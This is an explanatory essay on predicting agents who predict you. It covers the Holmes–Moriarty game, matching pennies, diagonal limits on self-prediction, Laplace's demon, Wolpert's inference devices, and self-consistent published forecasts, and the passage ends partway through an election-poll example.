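# Self-referential modelling: predicting others who respond to your own decisions

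## What it means to predict someone who is predicting you

Self-referential modelling means predicting agents whose behaviour depends on what they predict about the predictor. An agent (or player) is anything that chooses actions to get outcomes it prefers, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its model of another agent is whatever it uses to work out what that agent will do. Poker players, goalkeepers facing a penalty and firms setting prices against a rival all need such models. In each case, a good model of the opponent has to include the opponent's model of the predictor.

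Researchers in three fields have worked on the problem, though they have not always been answering the same question. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, decision theory studies what a single agent should do given its beliefs, and computability theory studies what programs can and cannot compute.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the train to Dover

The usual illustration comes from the Viennese economist Oskar Morgenstern, who took it from Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem" (1893). Sherlock Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, from which he hopes to escape to the Continent. As the train pulls out, he sees his enemy, Professor Moriarty, on the platform. Moriarty can hire a faster train, and the only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty kills Holmes. In Doyle's version, Holmes gets off at Canterbury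 and watches Moriarty's train go past on its way to Dover.

In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been cleverer. Moriarty would have foreseen that Holmes would get off at Canterbury and gone there himself. Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would have reacted again. Morgenstern wrote that with so much thinking "they might not have been able to act at all", or the less intelligent of the two would have given up at Victoria Station, making the journey unnecessary. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2023) quotes the passage at length.

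Morgenstern used the Holmes and Moriarty passage again in a 1935 essay, as Sakai recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games* (2021). He used it to criticize theories of general equilibrium, which often assumed that everyone in the market has perfect foresight. According to Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), Morgenstern argued that this assumption contradicts itself, because Holmes and Moriarty cannot both foresee correctly and both act on what they foresee. Hayek also remarked, in *Economics and Knowledge*, that theorists in several fields who tried to go beyond traditional equilibrium analysis had run into the question of foresight.

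After the 1935 essay the mathematician Eduard Čech pointed Morgenstern to a paper that John von Neumann had published in 1928, the same year as the forecasting book. It already contained the tool he needed. The two men met at Princeton in 1939, and the train reappears in the book they wrote together, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), this time with numbers attached. A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for a player. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces the payoffs to Moriarty:

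| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty gets off at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Catching Holmes at either station is worth 100 to Moriarty. If Moriarty goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, Holmes is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw. If Moriarty gets off at Canterbury while Holmes goes on to Dover, Holmes reaches the Continent and Moriarty loses 50. The game is zero-sum, so whatever Moriarty gains, Holmes loses, and one table covers both players.

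The way out is to choose a station at random, with the right odds. A rule that picks among actions with stated probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *p*. If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 100*p*. The first payoff rises with *p* and the second falls, so Moriarty's worst-case expected payoff is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/5, where both are 40.

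Holmes can do the same calculation from his side. If he goes to Dover with probability *q*, Moriarty's expected payoff is 100*q* from going to Dover and 100 − 150*q* from getting off at Canterbury. These are equal at *q* = 2/5, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 3/5. This holds Moriarty to an expected payoff of 40, which is also the most Moriarty can guarantee himself and is called the value of the game. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the most one player can guarantee himself on average equals the least to which the other can hold him.

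Neither man needs to out-think the other. Moriarty is assured of his 40 whatever Holmes believes or deduces, as long as Holmes cannot foresee how the coin will land. Morgenstern had shown that no forecast naming a definite station can hold once both men know it, but he had not ruled out other kinds of forecast.

The method is more reliable than the specific numbers. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* points out that the choice of payoffs is subjective, and changing them changes the answer. If Holmes's clean escape is scored as −100 for Moriarty instead of −50, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 2/3, while Holmes should go there with probability only 1/3. Holmes goes to Dover less often even though escaping there is worth more to him, because Moriarty has more reason to guard it.

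Even the inventors misinterpreted their result. On the original figures, Holmes has a 48% chance of meeting Moriarty and dying, a 16% chance of reaching the Continent, and a 36% chance of getting away at Canterbury. The last is Doyle's ending, and the most likely of the four combinations of stops. A footnote in the 1944 book concluded that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when the train leaves Victoria, and recalled Morgenstern's old suggestion that the journey was unnecessary. Carter rightly objects that this confuses the odds before the journey with its result. Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and with a 52% chance of surviving, he would be foolish to surrender on the platform.

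### Matching pennies and the basic terms

Take away the unequal payoffs and the train becomes matching pennies, the standard example of a game in which each player wants to out-guess the other. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them. If the pennies match, Even wins Odd's penny. If they differ, Odd wins Even's. The payoffs to Even are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
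|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

People thought about this kind of game before game theory existed. In *Bayesian Thought in Early Modern Detective Stories*, Kadane (2009) finds ideas very close to modern game theory in Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who discusses a children's guessing game called odd and even.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a forecast of what the others will do. Schipper and Zhou define a rational action the same way, relative to a belief about the opponents, and their definition doesn't require the belief to be accurate or justified. If Even is sure that Odd will show heads, heads is Even's best response, even if Even has no good reason to be sure.

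A Nash equilibrium adds the missing requirement that each player's strategy be a best response to the others' strategies, so a player who forecasts the others correctly has no reason to change. No cell of the table meets this requirement. From heads–heads, Odd would switch to tails, Even would then switch to tails, Odd would switch back to heads, and Even would do the same, returning them to heads–heads after four moves. The same cycle runs through the four cells of Moriarty's table.

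With mixed strategies there is exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show heads half the time. It is also a fixed point, a value that a function returns unchanged. Here the function's input is a forecast of how often Odd will show heads, and its output is how often Odd does so once Even has responded to the forecast and Odd has responded to Even. If the forecast is 70%, Even shows heads, so Odd shows tails and the output is 0%. If the forecast is 30%, Even shows tails, so Odd shows heads and the output is 100%. Only a forecast of 50% can be returned unchanged, because only then is Even indifferent between heads and tails and free to show each half the time, which leaves Odd indifferent too. In the train example, the corresponding forecast is that Holmes goes to Dover with probability 2/5.

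At the fixed point, neither player gains or loses by deviating alone, so the forecast by itself gives Odd no reason to show heads exactly half the time. In a zero-sum game, the reason is that the equilibrium mixture protects the player who uses it, while an opponent who guesses any other odds can exploit them. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium mixture may not offer this protection, and it is harder to explain why anyone would stick to it.

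### Where the circle comes from

Much strategic thinking involves nested expectations without being circular. A chess player considering a move has to predict the opponent's reply, which depends on what the player would do after that. But the opponent replies to the move actually made, so the player needs only conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what the other will do if the player takes a given action. For example, the player might predict that the opponent will move a bishop if the player moves a knight. Each forecast concerns a later point in the game, and the game ends. Since there is no reply to predict after the last move, the player can in principle reason backwards from there, though chess is far too big for anyone to do this in full.

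The train example can be changed so that, as in chess, one player sees the other's move before choosing. If Moriarty sees where Holmes gets off, Holmes can easily predict that Moriarty will catch him at either Canterbury or Dover, and the value to Moriarty is 100. If Holmes instead sees where Moriarty gets off, Moriarty knows that he will miss Holmes either way, so he goes to Dover for a payoff of 0 rather than lose 50 at Canterbury. The same payoff table is therefore worth 100, 40 or 0 to Moriarty, depending on who sees what. Morgenstern's puzzle arises only in the case worth 40, where neither man sees the other's action and each has to respond to a forecast of it.

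The circle then closes in five steps:

1. Holmes wants the best stop, so he needs to know where Moriarty will get off.
2. Moriarty will get off where he expects Holmes to be, so Holmes needs to know what Moriarty expects.
3. Moriarty forms his expectation by working through Holmes's reasoning. If he does this well, it matches the stop that Holmes in fact chooses.
4. So Holmes needs to know which stop he himself will choose.
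5. He will choose the best stop given where Moriarty gets off, which is what he set out to discover.

The third step creates the loop because it makes Moriarty's beliefs depend on Holmes's actual reasoning. If Moriarty instead relied on an old police file recording that Holmes always goes to Dover, Holmes would need to know only what was in the file, and nothing about himself. An opponent's beliefs about a player therefore create a loop only when they follow the player's actual reasoning, and the loop becomes stronger as the opponent gets better at predicting.

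It also changes the kind of forecast the player needs. The chess player needs only a conditional forecast of how his opponent will respond to each possible move. Holmes cannot complete the forecast "If I get off at Canterbury, Moriarty will be at ..." until he knows what Moriarty expects. For that he needs an unconditional forecast of what will in fact happen, including the action he is still deciding on.

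Theorists disagree about what a player should assume the opponent would do if the player chose differently. Nash equilibrium holds the opponent's strategy fixed while a player compares options, which makes sense if the opponent has already decided. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) rejects this assumption for players who can read each other's minds, using the telepathic Betazoids of *Star Trek* as an example. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When two Betazoids play, their choices always match, so both cooperate. On this view, perfectly predicting a choice is equivalent to seeing it, and conditional forecasts are again enough for deciding what to do.

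That works for the prisoner's dilemma, where matching can serve both players' interests. It also works on the train if only Moriarty is telepathic, in which case he catches and kills Holmes. It fails if both men are telepathic, because Moriarty must get off at the same stop as Holmes while Holmes must get off at a different one, which is a contradiction. So mind-reading removes the circle only in some games.

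Another approach treats this circular prediction as a sequence. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) compares two players who recursively predict each other to players in a repeated game who remember only the previous round. Each layer of prediction corresponds to a round. The analogy is imperfect because mutual predictors receive only one payoff, when they act, rather than one every round. They also run separate recursions, one of which may stop before the other, whereas a repeated game ends for both players at the same time.

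Whether Moriarty catches Holmes depends on where each of them gets off the train. If we start by assuming that Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's best response is to go to Dover too. Holmes's best response to that is Canterbury, Moriarty's is then Canterbury, and Holmes's is Dover again, so the cycle repeats. Moriarty catches Holmes if he thinks exactly one step further than Holmes does, but misses him if he thinks three steps further or one step less.

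### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Morgenstern's puzzle runs together several things that might go wrong, and a fix for one can leave the others where they were.

The fourth step of the loop calls for a self-model, the part of an agent's model that predicts the agent's own behaviour. If we treat the agent as a program, a finite list of instructions, then whether a complete self-model can exist becomes a question about what is computable, meaning what some program can work out in finite time. In general, a complete self-model cannot exist. A diagonal argument shows this by constructing a case that does the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) cites results of this kind by Binder and Wolpert, which show that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. This limit is modest because it rules out only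 completeness. Holmes could still have a partial model of himself that predicts his choice of railway station with perfect reliability.

A consistent forecast is a fixed point: it stays true when the players know it and act on it. Whether one exists does not depend on how anyone computes. Matching pennies has no consistent forecast that names a definite coin face for each player, but it does have one that gives probabilities. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomize over their actions.

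The answer also depends on what a player takes to be fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) assumes that others always anticipate an agent's choice, and would have done so had the agent chosen differently. It looks for outcomes that are "immune against their anticipation". In an example from *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), Peter moves first and can end the game or pass the move to Mary, who then picks one of two endings. If both foresaw the ending that is bad for Peter, he would end the game himself, Mary would never move, and the forecast would be false. That ending is therefore ruled out, so Mary picks the other, and Peter, foreseeing this, passes her the move. A more orthodox game theorist would object that by the time Mary moves, Peter has already passed, and nothing stops her from taking whichever ending gives her the higher payoff. The two sides agree on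 the rules and the payoffs but disagree about whether Peter's past move would have been different had Mary been about to choose differently.

On the train, either man can find the consistent forecast with a few lines of algebra, provided both use the same payoff table. If Moriarty works from an escape payoff of −50 and Holmes from −100, each can solve his own game correctly and still forecast the other wrongly. Moriarty will expect Holmes at Dover with probability 2/5, when the true probability is 1/3.

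Predicting someone who is predicting you can be hard because more than one forecast is consistent. Suppose two people are on the telephone and the line goes dead. If both ring back, both find the line engaged, and if neither does, the conversation ends. "The one who called first will ring back" and "the other one will ring back" are both consistent forecasts, because each comes true if both people believe it. Neither person can tell from the payoffs alone which forecast the other is relying on.

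## Why no predictor can fully predict itself

To choose a station, Holmes has to know which station he will choose. If we treat him as a program, the obvious way for him to find out is to run a copy of himself and see what it does. Two arguments show that he cannot rely on this. The first is based on the number of steps this would take, and applies only to exact copies. The second is a diagonal argument that covers every method of prediction a program could use.

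### Running out of time

Suppose an agent takes *T* steps to decide, and that part of the decision consists of consulting a self-model. The self-model replays the agent's decision step by step, and setting up the replay takes a further *c* steps, where *c* is at least 1. The replay lasts *T* steps, because that is how long the decision lasts. But the decision includes both the set-up and the replay, so

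*T* ≥ *T* + *c*

An agent can't predict itself by simulating itself in full, because no finite number of steps would be enough. The copy it starts reaches the same point and starts another copy, and none of them finishes. A faster computer doesn't help, because it shortens each step without reducing the number of steps.

The argument depends on the self-model replaying every step. Suppose a shortcut lets it predict a decision of *T* steps in only *T*/2. The requirement becomes *T* ≥ *T*/2 + *c*, which any *T* of at least 2*c* satisfies. Such shortcuts are common. A program that counts to a million and then prints "yes" takes more than a million steps to run, but anyone who reads its text can see what it will print. So the time argument rules out exact replay but leaves open whether some faster method always works.

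### The program that does the opposite

The diagonal argument closes that gap. Let *P* be any predictor, meaning a program that reads the text of another program and forecasts whether it will output 0 or 1. Now build a program *D* that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own text.
2. It runs *P* on that text.
3. If *P* forecasts 1, it outputs 0. If *P* gives any other answer, it outputs 1.

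If *P* forecasts 1, *D* outputs 0, and if *P* forecasts 0, *D* outputs 1. If *P* forecasts that *D* will never finish, *D* outputs 1 and finishes. The only other possibility is that *P* never answers, in which case *D* never outputs anything and *P* avoids error only by making no forecast. So any *P* either forecasts *D* wrongly or never answers. *D* is an agent that consults *P* about its own behaviour, so *P* is its self-model, and that self-model fails.

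Alan Turing used the same kind of construction in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His contrary program runs forever if it is forecast to stop, and stops if it is forecast to run forever. Dorst calls this program a "counterpredictive machine" in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*.

The endless copies in the time argument are a special case of this. Suppose *P* works by running whatever program it receives. Then *D* runs *P*, which runs *D*, which runs *P* again, and *P* never answers. If we make *P* stop after a billion steps and guess, it gives a wrong answer.

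We could patch *P* by adding a line with the right forecast for *D*. But the patched version is a new predictor, and the same method produces a new program that it fails to predict correctly.

Odd has a practical reason to play *D* in matching pennies, even though *D* may look like a mathematician's trick. Suppose Even shows whichever face *P* forecasts for Odd. If Odd has the text of *P* and enough time to run it, Odd can play *D* and win every penny for as long as *P* keeps producing forecasts.

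### Why self-description is not the obstacle

It is natural to be suspicious of *D*'s first step. A text that contains a complete copy of itself, plus some further instructions, would seem to have to be longer than itself. That would be true if the copy had to sit inside the text word for word, but a program can rebuild its text from a shorter piece. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is one in English:

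> Write out the following words, then write them again inside quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again inside quotation marks:"

A line of text can contain an instruction that makes anyone who follows it write out the whole line, including the instruction. The line does this by using the same words twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) extends this to programs that do something with their own text besides printing it. Let *Q* be any program that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other input *x*. The theorem guarantees a program *e* that, when it receives *x*, does whatever *Q* would do with *e*'s own text and *x*. The proof is short:

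1. For any program text *p*, let *s*(*p*) be the text of a program that takes an input *x* and runs *p* on the pair (*p*, *x*).
2. Let *R* be the program that takes a pair (*p*, *x*) and runs *Q* on (*s*(*p*), *x*). Let *r* be the text of *R*.
3. Let *e* be *s*(*r*). When *e* receives *x*, it runs *R* on (*r*, *x*), and *R* runs *Q* on (*s*(*r*), *x*). But *s*(*r*) is *e*, so *Q* has received *e*'s own text.

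To get *D*, let *Q* be the program that runs *P* on the text it receives and reverses the forecast. *D* then has a perfect description of both itself and *P*, but no program *P* can turn every such description into a correct forecast.

### What remains predictable

The diagonal argument shows that for every predictor *P* there is a program *D* that *P* fails to predict, but not that any single program defeats every predictor. Another program can easily predict *D* by running *P* and reversing its answer, provided *P* answers.

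Many agents can predict themselves. A program that always outputs 1 can correctly model itself with the single forecast "1". The same goes for a firm that never changes its prices. A predictor can also restrict itself to a certain class of programs. For example, it can forecast every program that finishes within a thousand steps by running it. But doing this takes the predictor more than a thousand steps, so it is not in the class it predicts.

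The argument also doesn't prevent *P* from being right nearly all the time. *P* fails on infinitely many programs, because we can add any number of useless lines to *D* and get a new program that also does the opposite of what *P* predicts. But how often *P* encounters such a program depends on who is writing the programs. An opponent at matching pennies has a reason to write one that someone writing payroll software lacks.

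### Laplace's demon and the contrary box

Philosophers came to the same problem through determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the universe at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence, often known as Laplace's demon, that knew every force and the position of every object and so would be certain of everything in the future. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks whether the demon could predict which of two lights a box will flash. The box flashes red if it is fed the forecast "green", and green if it is fed the forecast "red". Such a counterpredictive device is easy to build and is compatible with determinism, but if the demon has to feed its forecast into the box, the forecast will be wrong.

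Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor inside the world cannot fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in Popper's papers. Two amount to the claim that a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, or hold enough information about itself. The third, based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, is that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper concluded that the universe as a whole is indeterministic.

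These arguments do not prove as much as Popper wanted. For programs, the recursion theorem resolves the worry about self-description. A physical machine has the further problem that measuring its own state changes that state, but the box would defeat even a predictor with perfect information. Against the Gödel argument, Rummens and Cuypers object that a better predictor could refuse to consider mathematical questions and print an error message, and that this refusal would be easy to foresee. The objection works against Popper's example but not against *D*, because what a particular machine will output is a question about the physical world, and an error message does not answer it. Even so, Popper's conclusion doesn't follow, because the demon and the box can both be deterministic while the demon predicts the box incorrectly.

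Donald MacKay, writing mainly in the 1960s, asked what happens when a person hears a forecast of his own behaviour. In Takács's version, a man called Peter has a brain that works like clockwork, and a computer uses a complete description of that brain to forecast his decision. Reading the forecast changes Peter's brain, so the description is then out of date, but the forecast can still be correct. If the forecast is that Peter will help his neighbour mend a shed, and he sees no reason not to, he will still help after reading it.

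MacKay tried to rule out such cases by counting a forecast as true only if it would hold whether or not its subject heard it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers reasonably reject this, because what people do often depends on what they have heard and believed. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, also rejects the broader claim that no forecast can take into account that its subject will learn of it, citing adaptive control theory, a branch of engineering. So to defeat the forecast, Peter must both hear it and be contrary.

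Rummens and Cuypers reduce the puzzle to a few lines of algebra. *P* now stands for the forecast and *A* for the action, and each is either 0 or 1. The predictor's task is to make *P* = *A*. If the subject learns the forecast and always does the opposite, then *A* = not-*P*. A correct forecast would therefore require *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution, however much the predictor knows about the subject.

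The outcome is still definite. If the predictor outputs 0 whenever it cannot find a solution, it will output 0 here and the subject will choose 1. Everyone can work this out beforehand, including the predictor, so it knows what the subject will do but cannot announce it. The box limits what a predictor can say in public without limiting what it can know.

*D* is a bigger problem for the predictor because it runs the predictor itself and so doesn't need the prediction to be announced. Michael Scriven's 1965 version of the puzzle has the same design. Its subject has the same information and abilities as the predictor and works out the forecast independently, which raises the question of who calculates faster.

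### Predictors inside and outside the universe

An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, and its forecast is an event in that world. Rummens and Cuypers blame the paradox on this, and contrast the embedded predictor with an external one, which watches from outside the universe and has no effect on it. Write *U*₀ for the initial state of the universe. In a deterministic universe, *U*₀ fixes both the embedded predictor's forecast and the subject's action:

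*P* = *g*(*U*₀)
*A* = *h*(*U*₀)

The external observer makes a forecast *P*\*, and succeeds if *P*\* = *A*. This gives three equations in three unknowns, which always have a solution because *P*\* can take whatever value *A* has. The embedded predictor succeeds if *P* = *A*, which gives three equations in only two unknowns. The first two equations already determine *P* and *A*, which may not be equal.

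When the action depends on the forecast, the embedded predictor needs a fixed point, which is a solution to *P* = *f*(*P*). Rummens and Cuypers are too pessimistic in claiming that such equations generally have no solution. With two possible actions, there are only four ways to respond to a forecast: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last has no fixed point. With ten possible actions, about 35% of response rules have none, and the share levels off at about 37% as the number of actions grows. These figures don't account for how often people follow each rule, but they show that a rule has to be contrary in a fairly specific way to make every forecast wrong.

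Many forecasts also have no noticeable effect on their subject. Calculating Jupiter's orbit moves a little matter around, but an astronomer can ignore that matter's pull on Jupiter.

Victor Gijsbers argues that being outside the universe does not in itself protect a predictor. As Takács explains his view, an external demon must still use some procedure to derive its forecast from the initial state. If something inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can then do the opposite of what the demon forecasts, just as *D* does with *P*. Gijsbers therefore treats the paradox as another form of Turing's halting problem. Takács goes further and concludes that no deterministic system can ever be predicted. That is false, since a program that always outputs 1 can be predicted.

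Much of this disagreement disappears if we ask whether the question has a deadline. Suppose the universe runs like a computer program, and an external demon wants to know which light will be on at noon. It can find out by simulating the universe up to noon in a finite number of steps. To defeat the demon, the box would have to run the same simulation from inside, including a simulation of itself running the simulation. According to the time argument, noon would come before the box finished, and the demon would foresee this failure. Rummens and Cuypers are therefore right that the external predictor is safe for events with a date.

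If the question is instead whether some machine will ever stop, the demon may simulate forever without learning the answer, even from outside the universe. Gijsbers is right about this case, but the halting problem can't explain every case. Rummens (2024), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies to Gijsbers that undecidability is not at the root of all examples of the paradox. The box with two lights supports this reply, because it has only two possible inputs and anyone can check both in a few seconds.

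### Laws of nature or limits of calculation

It may still seem strange that the demon can fail when it knows the laws and the state of the universe and makes no mistakes.

Ismael has given two answers. In a 2016 book, as Dorst recounts, she took the paradox to support a Humean view of the laws of nature, on which laws summarize everything that ever happens rather than make it happen. The box's behavior is then part of what they summarize. If the demon bases its forecast on a supposed set of laws and the box does the opposite, those were never the true laws.

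By 2019 Ismael was arguing instead that determinism never implied that anything inside the universe could know enough to make such a prediction. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events fixes what happens next only if the list is complete, and no amount of observation can establish that it is. Special relativity leads to a similar result for another reason. No influence travels faster than light, so when the demon makes its forecast, there are always distant events that cannot yet have affected it but could affect the box before the box acts.

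Dorst objects that the demon doesn't need to know any of this, since it could guess the state of the universe correctly by luck. Different physics could also make the state easier to learn. Dorst imagines a universe like John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. If the grid had marked edges, an inhabitant could visit every cell and work out the complete state. The box would still make the forecast wrong, so a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation.

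Dorst therefore returns to the Humean answer, on which even a lucky guess about the laws is impossible, because the forecast based on the guess helps determine what the laws are. A serious drawback is that, by Dorst's own account, this answer requires that the future does not yet exist, a view that is hard to reconcile with relativity.

Computer programs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the calculation fails even if every guess that went into it was correct. *P* and *D* both run according to the rules of a programming language, which someone wrote down before either program existed. These rules are not summaries of what *D* does, and *P* still fails even if it contains all of them. The inhabitant of the grid is in the same position. Even with the right rules and the right state, it has to work out what it will itself feed into the box to work out what the box will do. It cannot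 replay every step in time, and any shortcut that lets it finish gives the wrong answer.

Dorst considers whether the demon might be unable to calculate what the laws imply, but only in universes whose laws no program can compute. An embedded predictor can fail even when an outsider could easily compute the laws. Dorst could reply that the demon has unlimited computing power by definition. But then nothing inside the universe can fit the definition, so we don't need a special theory of laws to explain why we never meet such a demon.

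The philosophers Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin think there is nothing to explain, because logic alone rules out a correct forecast coexisting with a working box that defies it. Dorst calls their case compelling and agrees that we cannot demand an explanation, but would still prefer one, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true.

Others dispute what the paradox means for free will. Syrakos (2023), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, argues against the claim that it makes room for freedom in a deterministic universe. Dzhafarov, in a review of that paper, disagrees with its main point but grants that, as far as the prediction goes, a demon trying to predict whether it will move in an hour faces only a variant of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Rummens and Cuypers sensibly observe that a machine can act contrary to a prediction without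 being free, and that a person can be both free and predictable.

The critics are right that the logic is simple, because it rests only on the fact that nothing equals its own negation. But they do not show that the situation is rare, and a player who gains by being unpredictable has good reason to create it.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) proves results of this kind without assuming anything about programs or the laws of physics. It begins with a set *U* of possible histories of the entire universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on this set. The setup function *X* describes how the device is set up in each history, including which question it is considering. The conclusion function *Y* gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer must occur in at least one history.

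Let Γ be some fact about the universe that varies between histories, such as the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value of Γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question whether Γ has that value. "Guarantees" means that the answer is correct in every history in which the device has that setup. Wolpert's smallest example has three histories, and with the sky at noon as the fact in question, it looks like this:

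| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Sky at noon Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?" in both histories where that setup occurs. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Will it be clear?" in the one history where that setup occurs. So the device infers the sky, although with setup 2 it always answers no, and is right only because that setup never occurs under a clear sky. Wolpert acknowledges that the definition gives credit for answers that are right by accident. This makes the definition a poor test of whether a device knows something, but it strengthens the impossibility results, because devices fail even by this generous standard.

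Wolpert's simplest theorem is that for every device, there is something it cannot infer. The proof uses the device's own answer, *Y*, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. To infer *Y*, the device would need a setup in which it correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?" The correct answer is yes when *Y* is −1 and no when *Y* is 1, so it is always −*Y*. The device would therefore need a setup in which *Y* = −*Y*, which is impossible for either value of *Y*.

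The result holds however powerful the device is. It would hold for a machine that could solve the halting problem, and Wolpert notes that it would also hold in a finite universe where signals travelled faster than light. That counts against tracing the paradox to computability alone, as Gijsbers does, or to relativity and missing information, as Ismael did in 2019. The theorem also applies to a team of devices that cover for each other's failures, because the team can be treated as one large device.

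Wolpert also considers whether two devices, Even and Odd, can infer each other. Wolpert calls them distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If Even infers Odd, it has a setup in which its answer always equals Odd's. If Odd infers Even, it has a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of Even's. These are the winning conditions for the two players in matching pennies, without the payoffs. If the devices are distinguishable, the two setups can occur together, and the answers would then have to be both equal and opposite, which is a contradiction. So two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other.

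A device strongly infers another if it can emulate the other completely. For each setup of the other device, and each question about the other's answer, the first device must have a setup that forces the other into that setup and answers the question correctly. Wolpert proves that no two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose Even and Odd could strongly infer each other. Odd would then have a setup in which its answer is the opposite of Even's, and Even would have a setup that forces Odd into that setup and makes the two answers equal. Putting Even into this setup would again make the answers both equal and opposite, which is impossible.

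These theorems are very general because they assume so little, but this also means they leave out much of what matters in a game. Time plays no part in them. Wolpert points out that the basic theorem would hold even if the device gave its answer after the event, or if its program already contained the correct answer. An inference must also be correct in every history, so a device that is wrong in one history out of a million fails, as does one that is usually wrong. And for any particular fact, some device can infer it.

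The assumption that the devices are distinguishable also matters. Suppose a single switch sets up both devices, so that their answers always agree when the switch is up and always differ when it is down. Each device then infers the other. Two copies of one program, started in the same state, may be linked in this way, in which case the theorem about distinguishable devices would not apply to them.

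The theorems also require each device to be able to answer every question about the other's answer, whereas a player needs only the forecasts that matter for its own choice. In matching pennies, at most one player can correctly forecast which face the other will show and act on that forecast, but in the telephone example both people can forecast correctly.

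## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The simplest loop has one forecaster and a public that reacts to the forecast. For example, a newspaper prints a poll before an election, and some readers change their vote because of it. The readers can see the poll, so they don't have to guess what the newspaper will print. The newspaper, like the chess player, therefore needs only conditional forecasts, one for each number it might print. The hard part is choosing a number that will still be right after everyone has read it.

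Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him by separating private predictions, which are not shared and so affect nothing, from public ones, which can alter events. They studied prices and found that a public prediction can account for its own effect. Herbert Simon reached the same result for election polls in a paper published the same year.

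Let *p* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote and *s* the share the candidate then gets. The public's reaction is a function *f*, so that

*s* = *f*(*p*)

A self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of this function, where *f*(*p*) = *p*.

### Why a consistent forecast usually exists

Suppose *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the vote jump. Then the forecaster's error, *f*(*p*) − *p*, also changes continuously as *p* rises from 0 to 1. If the newspaper prints 0%, the candidate can't get less than that, so the error is zero or positive. If it prints 100%, the candidate can't get more, so the error is zero or negative. The error can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so it must be zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast is self-consistent.

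Simon made the same argument with a diagram. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the result up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

For a single number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem covers several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties. By this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

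The theorem establishes only that a consistent forecast exists. A forecaster who doesn't know *f* may never find it by printing a number in the newspaper, watching the reaction and correcting the number. Knowing *f* makes this trial and error unnecessary, because the forecaster can solve the equation first and publish once.

### Three electorates

In a bandwagon electorate, voters drift towards whoever is ahead. Suppose a forecast of *p* leads to a vote share of *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, so every extra ten points in the forecast add three points to the candidate's vote. A consistent forecast equals the vote share it leads to, so *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1%.

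In an underdog electorate, voters turn against the leader. Suppose *f*(*p*) = 1.1 − 1.2*p*, with results limited to the range 0% to 100%. The consistent forecast is then 1.1/2.2, or 50%.

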